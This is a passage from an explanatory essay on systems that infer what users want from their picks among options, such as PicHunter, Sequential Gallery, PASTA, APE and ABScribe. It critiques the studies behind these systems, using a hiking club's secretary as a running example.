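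Experienced users needed only a second or two per round, so an average search took a few minutes. Users can tolerate picks that reveal little when each one is this quick. If a tool took 20 seconds to draw each new set of logos, a user would wait over 18 minutes across 55 rounds.

These figures are 30 years old, and a program today could compare pictures on far better features. But the people in these tests had the easiest kind of intent to communicate, because they could see the exact picture they wanted. Someone who asks for a logo has no such picture to check against, although they may also be happy with any of several results. *The Bayesian image retrieval system, PicHunter* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2000) later described the system's theory and further experiments. By then the system also had a new way of choosing what to display, described in *An Optimized Interaction Strategy for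 Bayesian Relevance Feedback* (1998). This method treated a selection as a comparison ("A is more relevant than B"), not as a verdict that A was relevant and B wasn't. Likewise, the secretary's click on the goat may mean only that she disliked the other three more.

### When the intent isn't on the list

One of the office secretaries was looking for a photograph of a flamingo. She said she selected images with curves like the bird's neck. PicHunter had no measure of curvature, so it treated her clicks as choices of colour, brightness and so on, and she never found the flamingo.

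The same can happen to the hiking club. Suppose the secretary cares most about legible stitching, which isn't among the four attributes. In a set that varies only the colour, she clicks the black logo because it has the strongest contrast. The tool repeats the question as a check, and she clicks black again. If it is set to treat each click as having a 70 per cent chance of being right, it now calculates a 94 per cent probability that she wants black, although she would be just as happy with a dark blue.

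Further picks don't correct this, because the tool only divides its probability among the intents it has listed. It may put almost all of that probability on one of the 256 logos even if the list leaves out what the secretary cares about. The 8 bits measure the tool's uncertainty within its list, and her real intent may take more bits to describe. Warning signs would include a high rate of "none of these" and repeated picks that the choice model gives a low probability.

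### Is the best set to show also the best set to learn from?

Cox and colleagues noticed a problem with how PicHunter always displayed the photographs it rated most likely to be the target. If a user who wanted an eagle in the sky clicked on an aircraft in the sky, the program would show many other aircraft before it reached an eagle. This made the program seem impressively able to understand what an aircraft was, but it lengthened the search. The researchers thought that showing less probable, more varied photographs might give the program more information, so they began working on ways to choose sets that would reduce the entropy as much as possible. *Psychophysical experiments on the PicHunter image retrieval system*, by Papathomas, Cox and colleagues, describes a version that uses entropy in this way to speed up the search.

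In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, under certain assumptions, the best set of options for covering what a user might want is also a best set for learning the user's preferences from their pick. A tool that offers drafts seems to face a conflict between these two purposes, but it may not when those assumptions hold.

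A set of options can be valued both as a recommendation and as a question about what the user wants. Its value as a recommendation is the expected utility of the option the user picks from it. Its value as a question is the expected utility of the best single option the system could recommend after learning the pick. The second value is always at least as high as the first, because the system can recommend whatever the user picked.

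The proof also needs a step in the other direction. When the system uses any set of four options as a question, each of the four possible answers would lead it to recommend some option. If the system instead showed the user those four recommended options directly, she could choose among them at least as well as the system could have chosen for her based on her answer. The new set's value as a recommendation is therefore at least as high as the old set's value as a question, so no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set.

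Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops that other researchers had devised. Each has a score for battery life and another for speed:

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and the rest are travellers who care only about battery life. B and C have the highest average utility, but a shop that shows those two gives every customer a utility of 0.6, compared with 1 if it shows A and D. With either pair, the shop can tell from the pick which kind of customer it has, as long as nobody makes a mistake. But with softmax picks and γ = 5, customers would choose the wrong laptop from B and C about 38 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for A and D.

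According to Viappiani and Boutilier, showing the options with the highest individual averages is best only if users pick at random. Otherwise, each option should be the favourite of a different likely kind of user.

In the hiking club example, measuring utility instead of bits changes which set of logos is better. Suppose each matching attribute is worth one point. If the first set varies only the subject, the logo she picks matches her intent on 1.75 attributes on average. If the logos differ on every attribute, it matches on 2.125. The tool can't improve on either average by recommending another logo right after the pick, so the all-different set is better both as a recommendation and as a question, even though it yields 1.67 bits instead of 2.

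### Mistakes, and the cost of finding the set

The result holds exactly for users who make no mistakes. It also holds when users are equally likely to pick any wrong option, provided the system may show fewer options than the maximum, because each extra option then adds a chance of error. With softmax picks, the best set to recommend may not be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier proved that it is nearly as good. This is because users seldom confuse options that differ greatly in utility, and confusing similar ones loses little utility. For four options, the shortfall is at most about 0.60/γ. With the figures used for the logos, that is less than a third of the value of getting one attribute right.

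Finding the best set can still take a lot of computation. There are about 175 million ways to choose four logos from 256. A *greedy* method repeatedly adds the logo that most improves the set, and needs only about a thousand evaluations. If users pick without error, the resulting set is worth at least 63 per cent as much as the best one. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this method to choose which options to show users, and relies on the limit on softmax losses to justify ignoring users' mistakes during the search.

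### Where real drafts depart from the assumptions

The theorem covers only a single round. If the secretary might stop after her first pick, the all-different set is better for her. But it leaves an average of 6.33 bits unknown, and three more picks from four options can supply at most 6 bits. A tool can guarantee identifying the exact logo in four rounds only if it starts with a set that yields the full 2 bits, such as the one that varies only the subject.

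The system must also start with the relevant attributes and a rule for combining them, so that it has to estimate only how much each attribute matters to this user. That is plausible for laptops in a catalogue, but generated drafts have qualities that nobody planned. The boot may come out clumsy and the goat charming, and if the secretary clicks the goat for that reason, the tool will record a preference for goats. Showing her the same drawings again would repeat the error. The tool would have to redraw the subjects several times to separate her preference for a subject from the quality of one drawing.

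The softmax formula predicts choices poorly when some options are near-copies, which are common when drafts come from one model. Suppose the secretary likes a mountain badge and a boot equally and would click each half the time. If the tool adds a nearly identical second mountain badge, the formula gives each badge a one-third chance, so the boot falls from 50 to 33 per cent. She would more likely still choose the boot about half the time and split the rest between the two mountains. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that adding an option never changes the relative chances of the others. Viappiani and Boutilier call this assumption, part of *Luce's choice axiom*, one of the more controversial in the theory of choice.

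They also assume that the user has a true utility function before seeing the first set of options, though they acknowledge research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they decide. If seeing the goat made the secretary want a funny logo, the tool would wrongly treat her click as evidence that she had wanted one all along.

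## How do systems turn a series of picks into a better result?

A system that works through several rounds has to store information from each pick and use it to choose the next set of options. The information it can usefully store depends on how it makes the options. A photo editor can record that the user preferred one group of slider settings to the others. A tool that draws logos from written prompts has no sliders, so it has to keep track of prompts or attributes.

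### Searching a space of sliders

Suppose the hiking club's secretary wants to improve a photo of the last hike for the club's website. Her photo software has 12 sliders that control brightness, contrast, saturation and the colours of the photo's dark, middle and bright areas. Even with only ten positions per slider, there are a trillion possible versions, and she doesn't know which sliders would bring back the evening light she remembers.

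*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) describes a system that lets people search such a space by clicking on pictures. It uses *preferential Bayesian optimisation*, which assumes that the user's taste gives every setting *x* a score, *g*(*x*), whose formula is unknown. The method looks for the setting with the highest score in as few comparisons as possible. The user never has to state a score, which Koyama and colleagues think would be unreliable because people don't yet know what else is possible and their standards shift as they look. Picking the best of several pictures is easier to do consistently.

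From the picks so far, the program estimates *g* for every setting and works out how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so each pick also gives it some information about settings the user hasn't seen. It then calculates the *expected improvement* of each setting:

EI(*x*) = average of max(*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*⁺), 0)

Here *x*⁺ is the best setting so far, and the average is over all the values *g*(*x*) might have. A setting that turns out worse counts as zero, since the user can keep the one she has.

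Suppose the best photo so far has a score of 7. A setting close to it also has an estimated score of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another setting, in a region the secretary hasn't seen, has an estimated score of only 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If both estimates follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.08 for the nearby setting and 0.38 for the unfamiliar one. The program would try the unfamiliar setting, although the resulting photo has a 63 per cent chance of scoring lower than her best so far.

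Early versions of the method showed the user two pictures, one made with the best setting so far and one made with the setting that had the highest expected improvement. In 2017, Koyama and others replaced the pair with a slider that ran from one to the other. Sequential Gallery extends the slider to a flat, diamond-shaped slice through the 12-dimensional space. The current best is at the centre and the setting with the highest expected improvement is at one corner, which fixes one diagonal. The program sets the other diagonal at a right angle to the first, in the direction that gives the highest expected improvement averaged over 25 points on the slice.

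The secretary sees the plane as a 5-by-5 grid of photos with the current best in the middle. She clicks the photo she likes most, and the next grid shows a quarter of the area, centred on her pick. Four such rounds make up one *plane search*, in which she can reach any of 3,721 points if they are all within the sliders' range.

After all four rounds, the program stores a single comparison, that she preferred her final photo to the ones at the centre and the four corners of the plane. It could also record the other photos she passed over, but Koyama and colleagues left them out to save computation. The program then updates its estimate of *g* with a softmax choice model and builds a new plane around the best setting. There are no picks before the first plane, so the program runs it in a random direction through the middle of the range.

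### Does the learning help, or just the grid?

To test the search without people, Koyama and colleagues replaced the user with mathematical functions whose best settings they knew, and ran each method 50 times. Offering planes worked much better than offering lines at every stage. Planes had a built-in advantage, because each plane contains the line that the older method would have offered, and the simulated user always found the best point on the plane.

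The comparison with random planes is more informative. These planes were also centred on the current best, but the program chose their direction without using its estimate of *g*. The table shows how long the two kinds of plane performed about equally well.

| Function | Parameters | Plane searches before a detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single smooth peak | 5 | 1 |
| Single smooth peak | 15 | 6 |
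| Curved ridge | 10 | 4 |
| Curved ridge | 20 | 10 |

After that, the planes chosen with the estimate of *g* did better than random planes, though random planes caught up again on the easiest function once both methods had nearly reached the peak. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the first few comparisons cover so little of a large space that the program explores almost at random anyway.

Six people, five of them novices, then each used the system with 12 sliders to improve two photos. Each task lasted 15 plane searches, and participants pressed a "satisfied" button when they were happy with the photo. They pressed it in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.4 searches, or about 80 seconds at 14.8 seconds per search. In the remaining task, the participant had liked the original photo and wasn't sure whether to press the button at the start.

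These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. In the simulations with 10 and 15 parameters, learned planes began to outperform random ones after about as many searches as participants took to report being satisfied. Much of the participants' success may therefore have come from the grid and from building on the best photo so far, rather than from the estimate of *g*. Giving some participants random planes would have tested this.

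One participant said they chose photos "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". The method assumes that *g* stays fixed, so it weights the first comparison as heavily as the latest. Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard old picks when their taste changes.

The method also needs options that vary smoothly and that people can judge at a glance. In a second application, designing human body shapes, the researchers had to reduce the grid to 3 by 3 because the differences were too fine to see in smaller pictures. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with more than about 20 parameters, and an animated character's face may have 50 or more. A follow-up, *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025), keeps the same kind of grid but draws on earlier preferences, as its title indicates, so the search doesn't have to start from nothing.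 Neither version can handle a choice between fonts or layouts, because these have no intermediate settings.

### Choosing prompts with the help of other people's picks

An image model can draw both a boot and a mountain if the prompt includes them, so a system can search among prompts instead of settings. Google's PASTA system, described in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025), does this over five rounds.

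The secretary might type "a hiking club logo". In each round, she sees 16 images in four columns. The four images in each column come from the same longer version of her request, such as "a hiking club logo, a boot in a single black line", which she doesn't see. She picks the column that contains the best image.

To prepare the next round, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads the session history and writes 25 candidate prompts. It sorts them into five categories of five, such as rephrasings, added details, or different breeds for a picture of a dog. A smaller model scores every candidate, and the system takes the best one in each category and uses the top four of those.

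After a pick, the system stores only a longer history. For the scoring model, this history consists of the original request, the four prompts behind each set of images, and the prompt for the one the user picked. The model can process only text, not the images, so it can't tell whether a user dislikes goats or just disliked one badly drawn goat.

Each prompt's score estimates how satisfied the user will be at the end of the fifth round if the system uses that prompt now. A formula that estimates future results this way is called a *value function*. A prompt can score well in the first round because it is likely to lead to a satisfying result later, even if its own images won't be the final choice.

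The system calculates the value of a set as the average of its four scores. It therefore needs only 25 scores, rather than one for each of the 3,125 ways to choose four prompts from four different categories. But an average can't reflect how well the options complement each other, which was what mattered in Viappiani and Boutilier's laptop example. A boot that would be useful next to three mountains gets the same score next to three other boots. PASTA's rule of one prompt per category partly guards against this.

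### How PASTA learns what users like

The value function has to learn from complete sessions, and about 100 paid raters provided more than 7,000. Each rater thought of a specific image, described it in at most 12 words, and then picked a column in each of five rounds. At this stage the system chose among Gemini's candidate prompts at random so that the data would include many kinds of sets.

Nabati and colleagues then built a model of the users to simulate over 30,000 further sessions. They assumed that users belong to a limited number of types. Each type has its own way of scoring an image for a given request, and a softmax formula turns these scores into the probability that a user of that type picks each column.

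The program infers the types, and who belongs to each, from people's picks. It uses a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. First it uses each person's picks to estimate how likely they are to belong to each type. Then it adjusts each type's scores to better predict the picks of its likely members. The researchers trained the model first on large public collections of image preferences and then on their own raters' sessions. After the first stage, some types already favoured recognisable subjects, such as animals or food.

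Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and one type picks a cartoon 60 per cent of the time while the other does so 10 per cent of the time. After the secretary picks one cartoon, the chance that she belongs to the first type is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. After she picks a second, it is 97 per cent. Learning from other people can therefore let a system infer a lot from a few picks. The model's predictions stopped improving at around 16 types, and telling 16 equally common types apart takes 4 bits of information, which two error-free picks from four options could provide.

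However, a user type describes general taste, while the secretary's intent concerns one logo. A system might infer from her type that she likes cartoons, but it can't infer that the club named its mountain hut after a goat.

The user model predicted raters' behaviour correctly about 70 per cent of the time in two tests. One was predicting which column a rater would pick, where guessing would be right roughly 25 per cent of the time. The other was predicting whether the rater preferred their latest pick to the one before, where guessing would be right roughly 50 per cent of the time. The model assumes that picks depend on preference alone, but Nabati and colleagues acknowledge that a column's position and the earlier rounds can also influence people. If users tend to click the column on the left, the model treats those clicks as a preference for something in the images.

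The researchers trained the value function with *implicit Q-learning*, which learns from recorded sessions without testing new sets on users. Satisfaction counts only in the last round. The method works backwards from there, so the value of a set in round four depends on the value of the history it led to in round five.

Because the recorded sets were random, their average result would understate what a system could achieve by choosing sets well. The method therefore gives results above its current estimate a weight of 0.7 and results below it 0.3. If half the sessions with a similar history ended with a satisfaction of 0.4 and half with 0.8, its estimate is 0.68 instead of the average, 0.6.

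The satisfaction figures came from the user model, even for the human sessions. The program worked out each rater's most likely type and used that type's score, although the raters had stated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. So an error in the user model could also affect the version that learned only from human sessions.

### Why simulated users gave the wrong ranking

Nabati and colleagues trained three versions of PASTA, one on the human sessions, one on the simulated sessions and one on both. Raters used each version and an untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, and said in each round whether the images they chose were better or worse than in the previous round. The version trained on both did best. The version trained only on human sessions also beat the untrained model, but the one trained only on simulated sessions did slightly worse than the untrained model.

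A test with 1,000 simulated sessions gave a different ranking. The version trained only on simulated data came first with a score of 9.26, ahead of 8.81 for both kinds of data and 8.7 for human data. It did best because it was trained to satisfy the same simulated users that judged it. The simulated sessions were still useful, since adding them to the human data also improved the results with real raters. But if the researchers had tested only on simulated users, they would have chosen the version that real raters scored lowest.

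In a further test, raters compared the images from the last round directly. Nabati and colleagues report an "85% relative improvement" over untrained Gemini, and 20 per cent when they switched to another image model, Flux.1, without retraining PASTA. They give no formula for these figures, but the first could plausibly mean that PASTA's images won 85 per cent more often than Gemini's. Without ties, PASTA would then have won about 65 per cent of the comparisons, and about 55 per cent with Flux.1. The figures don't mean that 85 per cent of raters preferred PASTA.

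Two details of the tests make the size of the improvement less certain. To get faster responses, the researchers replaced the process of scoring 25 candidates with a single Gemini model trained to imitate PASTA. They also couldn't randomly assign raters to the different versions during the same period, and they warn that the timing and the choice of available raters may have biased the results.

### Asking about one attribute at a time

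PASTA's columns can differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a user picked one. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* (APE) avoids this by varying one attribute per round. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method with the example of a hiker who wants an app icon for her club's events. The system asks what the main element should be and shows her pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails.

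After each pick, APE adds an entry to a list, such as "main element: mountain". The user can view and edit this list at any time. When she asks for a finished image, a language model turns the list into a detailed prompt.

To choose the next question, the system has a language model suggest attributes that matter for the request, given the list so far, and several values for each. The model then describes a number of complete images that would fit the list. If half of them contain the club's full name and half its initials, the system treats each as 50 per cent likely. For each attribute, it multiplies the entropy of these probabilities by the attribute's estimated importance for the result, and it asks about the attribute with the highest product.

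Suppose the secretary has already chosen a boot. The table shows how APE might compare three possible questions, with invented figures.

| Attribute | Probabilities of the values | Entropy (bits) | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main colour | 90% black, 10% green | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Lettering | 50% full name, 50% initials | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Lacing | four patterns, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

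APE's question would be about the lettering. Colour matters more, but the system can already predict that answer with fair confidence. Its predictions are least certain for the lacing, which hardly affects the logo.

For the lettering, she would see two labeled pictures of a boot, one with the full name and one with the initials. APE draws both from the same starting noise with the same settings and changes only the part of the prompt about the lettering. If neither suits her, she can choose "Other" and type an answer.

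The formula assumes that an answer removes all doubt about the attribute. Once an entry is on the list, the system doesn't ask about it again, so later picks can't correct a careless click as they could in Sequential Gallery. The user has to notice the wrong entry herself, but this is easier than in PASTA, where the history is hidden and there is no entry to change.

### How much does the choice of question add?

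Wen and colleagues first tested APE with a language model simulating the user. The model had a target picture to match in one set of tasks and a detailed written brief in the other, which consisted of 29 professional design tasks from the IDEA-Bench collection. It answered up to 15 questions, and the researchers measured how closely the resulting image resembled a reference image.

The study compared APE with three alternatives. One used the original short request, and another had a language model rewrite the request without asking the user anything. The third, like APE, asked the user questions, but the language model chose them without the formula. The table shows two measures of similarity for the design tasks, and higher numbers mean a closer match.

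| Method | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions without the formula | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| APE | 0.613 | 0.621 |

Asking questions without the formula produced 88 per cent of APE's improvement on the first measure and 85 per cent on the second. The remaining differences are much smaller than the margins of error (about 0.14 and 0.09), though these margins also include differences between tasks that affected both methods alike. On a third measure, of whether the image fits its written description, all the methods scored between 0.674 and 0.678.

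For logos, the two ways of asking were practically tied. APE scored 0.631 against 0.625 on DINOv2 and 0.568 against 0.574 on DreamSim. For business cards, the questions without the formula did better on both measures. The formula seems to matter more for speed, since APE's images improved faster over the first few rounds. That speed could help, because a real user is unlikely to answer 15 questions about a business card.

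These simulated users also had a complete intent from the start, so the test is a fair check of how well APE draws out a known intent. It doesn't show how APE works for someone who is still deciding what they want.

### APE with 128 people

Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people online and assigned each person one of eight tasks, such as designing a logo, a poster or an ideal room. Half used APE. The others wrote and revised their own prompts, as they would with an ordinary image generator. Everyone had up to 15 minutes.

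Afterwards, participants rated statements about how well the system had supported what they wanted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined these ratings into four scores and added them up, giving a total between 4 and 28. The average total was 19.8 per cent higher with APE (21.84) than with manual prompting (18.23), an average difference of 0.9 points per score on the seven-point scale.

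Wen and colleagues call this total "perceived alignment", but only some of the statements are about whether the image matched the user's intent. Others concern whether the system helped users clarify what they wanted or made them think of a wider range of images. A tool that asks questions would probably score well on these even if its final images were no better.

The researchers also found no significant differences in the mental effort, time pressure, frustration and other kinds of workload that participants reported. About ten questions per person evidently didn't make the task much more tiring, though this doesn't prove that the workload was the same.

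People using APE generated an average of 4.9 images before they were satisfied, compared with 8.1 for the other group. These figures exclude the example images shown with every question. If each question came with four, an average user would also have seen over 40 examples. APE therefore seems to have saved people some rewriting and judging of results, but it probably didn't save any computation.

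Participants chose "Other" in only 4.59 per cent of their answers, and 46 of the 64 people in the APE group never used it. The options may nearly always have included something suitable, but Wen and colleagues point out that some people may have settled for an option that was only close, because clicking takes less effort than typing. Participants rated 53 per cent of the questions as useful. A question that doesn't seem useful can still help, for example by confirming something the system had only guessed, but several people wished they could skip questions or go back.

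Less experienced users may gain the most from such a system. In the manual group, people who used image generators at least weekly gave a total score of 19.7, and those who used them less often gave 17.6. With APE, both kinds of user gave about 21.8. The study was too small to confirm that experience changed how much APE helped.

### What the comparisons leave open

The group using APE had several advantages over the group that typed. APE asked them questions, offered pictures as answers and had a language model write the final prompt. One participant's 21-word request for a bedroom became a 160-word prompt, which few people would write by hand. Any of these differences could have raised the ratings, so the study can't show how much the pictures contributed.

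The simulations suggest that automatic rewriting explains only a small part of the benefit. It accounted for 30 per cent of APE's improvement on one measure and 4 per cent on the other. To find out what the pictures add, a study would need a group that gets the same questions with only the labels as answers. Labels would probably work as well as pictures for "full name or initials", but pictures should help a lot when the user is choosing between two drawing styles whose names they don't know.

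The tests of the three systems compared very different things:

| Test | Who made the picks | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Gallery, simulation | Mathematical functions | How the system chose each plane |
| Sequential Gallery, user study | Six people | Nothing |
| PASTA | Paid raters | How the system had learned to choose prompts |
| APE, simulation | Language models | Whether and how the system asked questions |
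| APE, user study | 128 people | The whole system or manual prompting |

This makes it impossible to rank the systems by their reported gains. PASTA's 85 per cent comes from comparing a trained system with an untrained one that also received the user's picks, while APE's 19.8 per cent comes from comparing a system that asks questions with one that doesn't. None of the human studies tested whether storing picks helps at all. Such a test would need two groups to use the same interface for the same number of rounds, with the system taking earlier picks into account for only one group.

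### Learning from picks between texts

Users have to read each text option, so systems usually show two or three at a time and try to learn as much as possible from each pick. They can, for example, start from what earlier users liked, as PASTA does with its user types.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) describes an AI tutor with six teaching styles. Each time a student asks a question, the tutor shows answers in two of the styles and the student picks one. The system learns from completed sessions which combinations of preferences are common, then uses the current student's picks to work out which combination fits that student.

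Puech measures failure by *strong regret*, which adds up how far each of the two answers falls short of the best available one. If the best answer is worth 9 to the student and the system shows answers worth 9 and 6, the strong regret is 3, even though the student got the best answer. This makes sense for a student who has to read both answers, because a poor one wastes time. Trying an unfamiliar style can add to the regret, so the system has to weigh that risk against what it might learn. The students in the tests were language models with hidden preferences, so PASTA's experience with simulated users is a reason for caution here too.

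*T-POP* (2025) uses picks to learn a formula that predicts which text the user would prefer. The formula steers a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's parameters. The system chooses what to ask the user with *dueling bandits*, a family of methods that compare options in pairs and balance learning more about the user against using what they have already learned. Such a formula can adapt to preferences that are hard to name, but the user can't read or correct it.

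*FrankenReport* (2026) stores a user's preferences as a written profile, which the user could check. Users read three drafts of each section of a report and say which is best. A language model then summarises their picks in four to six sentences that describe what they consistently like and dislike. Written profiles are easy to edit, but a language model may find a pattern in unrelated picks.

*DimSteer* (2026) goes further by replacing whole drafts with controls for particular features of style. A writer who sees a control for directness or warmth may realise that a message is too deferential without reading several versions of it. Using the control also makes it clear which feature the writer wants to change, much as APE's questions do. But the writer can only adjust the features on display, and may not be able to tell from a control alone how the changed message will sound.

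## When does a pick need words, edits or tests to go with it?

Suppose the hiking club's secretary asks for four versions of a letter to a landowner whose field the club wants to cross. A pick is enough if she can see that one of the letters is right. But all four may offer to pay for access, which the club can't afford, and she can't explain that to the tool with a click. She may like the opening of one letter and the closing of another. One letter may be perfect except for the date of the hike. Or all four may look equally good, although one promises, in half a sentence she skims over, that the club will repair the fence.

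A few words would remove the payment, and an edit would correct the date or join the two letters. The fence is harder, because she can't correct a difference she hasn't noticed. This problem is common with computer programs, where tests can reveal differences that people miss when they read the code.

### Saying "cheaper" instead of picking

Much of the research on adding words to picks comes from online shopping. A *conversational recommender system* suggests a few products and uses the customer's reaction to choose the next few. The customer can react by picking the best product so far (roughly, "show me more like this") or by giving a *critique*. *Dynamic Critiquing* (Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues) describes a critique as a preference for moving one feature in a particular direction, such as wanting a "less expensive" restaurant.

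When the secretary is buying caps for the club, she can say "cheaper" even if she wouldn't buy any of the caps on display. This avoids the credit-assignment problem because it names the attribute, but the shop still doesn't know how much cheaper the cap should be or what colour she wants. She also has to know that the price is what bothers her.

The number of rounds depends heavily on what the shop shows next. Suppose it sells 64 caps, one at each whole-pound price from £1 to £64. It first shows the £40 cap, but the secretary wants the £10 one. If the shop responds to each click on "cheaper" with the most similar cheaper cap, she sees £39, then £38, and reaches £10 after 30 clicks. If it shows the cap in the middle of the remaining price range instead, she sees £20, then £10, and needs only two clicks.

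The same problem affects picks, because a shop that responds to each pick with the most similar products can only change its suggestions in small steps. McGinty and Smyth (2003), in *On the Role of Diversity in Conversational Recommender Systems*, describe how earlier recommenders favoured products similar to the customer's request or profile. They argue that the products in a set should also differ from each other, but warn against simply adding existing methods for increasing variety. Variety could backfire once the secretary has found an £11 cap that she almost likes, because a set that ranges from £2 to £60 would take her away from it.

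So variety helps while the customer is far from what she wants and gets in the way when she is close. The system can get a clue about which is the case by keeping her last pick in the next set. If she prefers one of the new caps, the search is making progress, and it makes sense to show more like that one. If she clicks the old cap again, none of the new ones was better, and the system should try something different, though she may have already found the cap she wants. Keeping the last pick also means she can't lose a good option by exploring, but it leaves room for only three new products in a set of four. Sequential Gallery, the photo-editing system, similarly puts the current best photo in the middle of each grid.

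McGinty and Smyth (2006, *Adaptive Selection*) examined a method that uses both critiques and picks and emphasises variety over similarity. They report that it dramatically improved recommenders under several experimental conditions. They credit the improvement to how the system selects products, so a tool may benefit whether its users pick or critique. Other researchers have continued to work with picks alone. The recommender in *Navigation-by-preference* (Rana and Bridge, 2020) learns what the customer wants at the moment from her picks, and gets her lasting tastes from her profile.

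When the secretary asks for a less formal letter, the tool writes a new one, which may lack the opening that the secretary liked. Shops don't have this problem, because asking for a cheaper cap doesn't change any of the caps.

### Keeping the good parts of several drafts

When an option is nearly right, the user can often finish it herself. The secretary can correct a date in a few seconds and be sure that nothing else will change. She can also combine drafts, which makes a small set much more useful.

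Suppose a tool offers a user four letters, each with an opening, a request and a closing, and each part has a 30 per cent chance of suiting her, independently of the others. A whole letter then has a 2.7 per cent chance of suiting her (0.3³), and the chance that at least one of the four does is about 10 per cent. If she can take each part from any letter, she has a 76 per cent chance of finding a good version of any given part and a 44 per cent chance of finding all three (0.76³). There are 64 possible combinations of parts (4 × 4 × 4), so her choice could give the tool up to 6 bits of information about what she wants, compared with at most 2 bits if she picks one letter.

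The parts still have to fit together. A chatty opening, for example, may sound odd before a stiff request. Reza, Dushniku and colleagues (2023) built *ABScribe*, an editor that lets writers check the fit. Writers can store several versions of any stretch of text, such as a sentence, in the same place. Each version has a button above the text. Pointing at a button previews that version within its paragraph, and clicking switches to it. A sidebar lists all the versions.

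The writer can also type an instruction, such as "make it shorter", to have GPT-4 produce a new version. ABScribe turns each instruction into a button that the writer can apply to any other passage. These buttons resemble critiques, since many of them make a change in one direction, but they affect only the selected passage.

Reza and colleagues compared ABScribe with a similar editor that had a chat assistant in place of the version buttons. Twelve writers used both, one for an email and the other for a social media post. In each task, they had 15 minutes to explore eight versions of each of three passages. They reported a workload 1.20 standard deviations lower with ABScribe and rated its revision process 2.41 standard deviations higher.

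These are very large differences, but the test favoured ABScribe. Someone managing 24 versions in 15 minutes will appreciate a place to store them, but a secretary who wants two versions of a closing sentence would gain much less. Some of the 11 statements the writers rated also described things ABScribe was designed to do, such as reusing instructions and avoiding clutter. Reza and colleagues didn't measure whether the final texts were better or how many versions the writers used.

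The interviews are better evidence that the tool helps. About halfway through the task with the ordinary editor, one writer couldn't find a version they remembered liking, so they gave up and used whatever was at hand to finish. Another said the ordinary editor would have pushed them to commit to a sentence before they had seen how the alternatives turned out.

ABScribe is less suited to merging two versions of the same passage. One writer said it might be easier to move a small part of one version into another if all the versions were laid out one after the other, although the sidebar also served this purpose. A self-described messy editor liked having everything in the document, where they could mix several versions. Reza and colleagues suggest a button that would expand the versions for comparison and then collapse them again.

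Several writers gave shorter and more general instructions when they knew that ABScribe would turn them into buttons, and one said that chatting had slightly encouraged more nuance. A general instruction like "make it warmer" makes a good button because it can be reused, but the letter may need a specific one that is useful only once, like "mention last year's hike before asking about the field."

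### Choosing between results instead of programs

Suppose the secretary asks a coding tool for a program that lists everyone who signed up for both the Saturday and the Sunday hike. The tool writes two programs, one that lists each shared name only once and another that repeats a name if it appears more than once on both sign-up lists. The programs look similar, and so do their results on most weekends. But the club has two members called Anna Berg. If both sign up for both days, the first program lists their name only once, and the secretary books one bus seat too few.

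She could find the difference by reading the code, if she knows how. It's easier to run both programs on two lists that each contain Anna Berg twice. One program returns "Anna Berg" and the other "Anna Berg, Anna Berg". Then she only has to choose between these results, which anyone who knows the club can do.

A tool can find such a revealing case automatically by writing several programs, running them all on a range of inputs and looking for an input where they disagree. The secretary doesn't have to think of the two Annas herself, which matters because if she had thought of them, she probably wouldn't have made such an ambiguous request.

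### Browsing programs or answering questions about them

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, compared this method with letting people inspect the programs. In *programming by example*, the user shows the computer a few results they want, and the computer finds programs that would produce them. Excel's FlashFill works this way. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit a few examples, because the parts of a program combine freely. If there are a thousand ways to describe where a name starts and a thousand to describe where it ends, there are a million ways to extract it.

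Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from documents. The user highlights a few author names in a bibliography, for example, and FlashProg generates a program that highlights the rest, sometimes incorrectly. The researchers added two ways to correct these mistakes. *Program Navigation* describes the most likely program in English and offers up to five alternatives for each part. *Conversational Clarification* runs that program and some alternatives on the user's document, finds a place where their results differ and asks the user what to highlight there. The user might choose "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither. FlashProg uses the answer as another example and searches for a program again. In the study, people never needed more than five of these questions for one kind of data.

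Twenty-nine people, most of them with programming experience, extracted data from three files. Each person used the basic tool alone on one file, Program Navigation on another and Conversational Clarification on the third. The researchers had chosen places in each file where mistakes were likely and counted the errors there.

People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic tool (*p* = 0.01). They also seemed to make fewer with Program Navigation. The paper calls both reductions significant, but the second narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.06). Errors did not differ significantly between the two additions, and neither addition significantly changed how long the tasks took.

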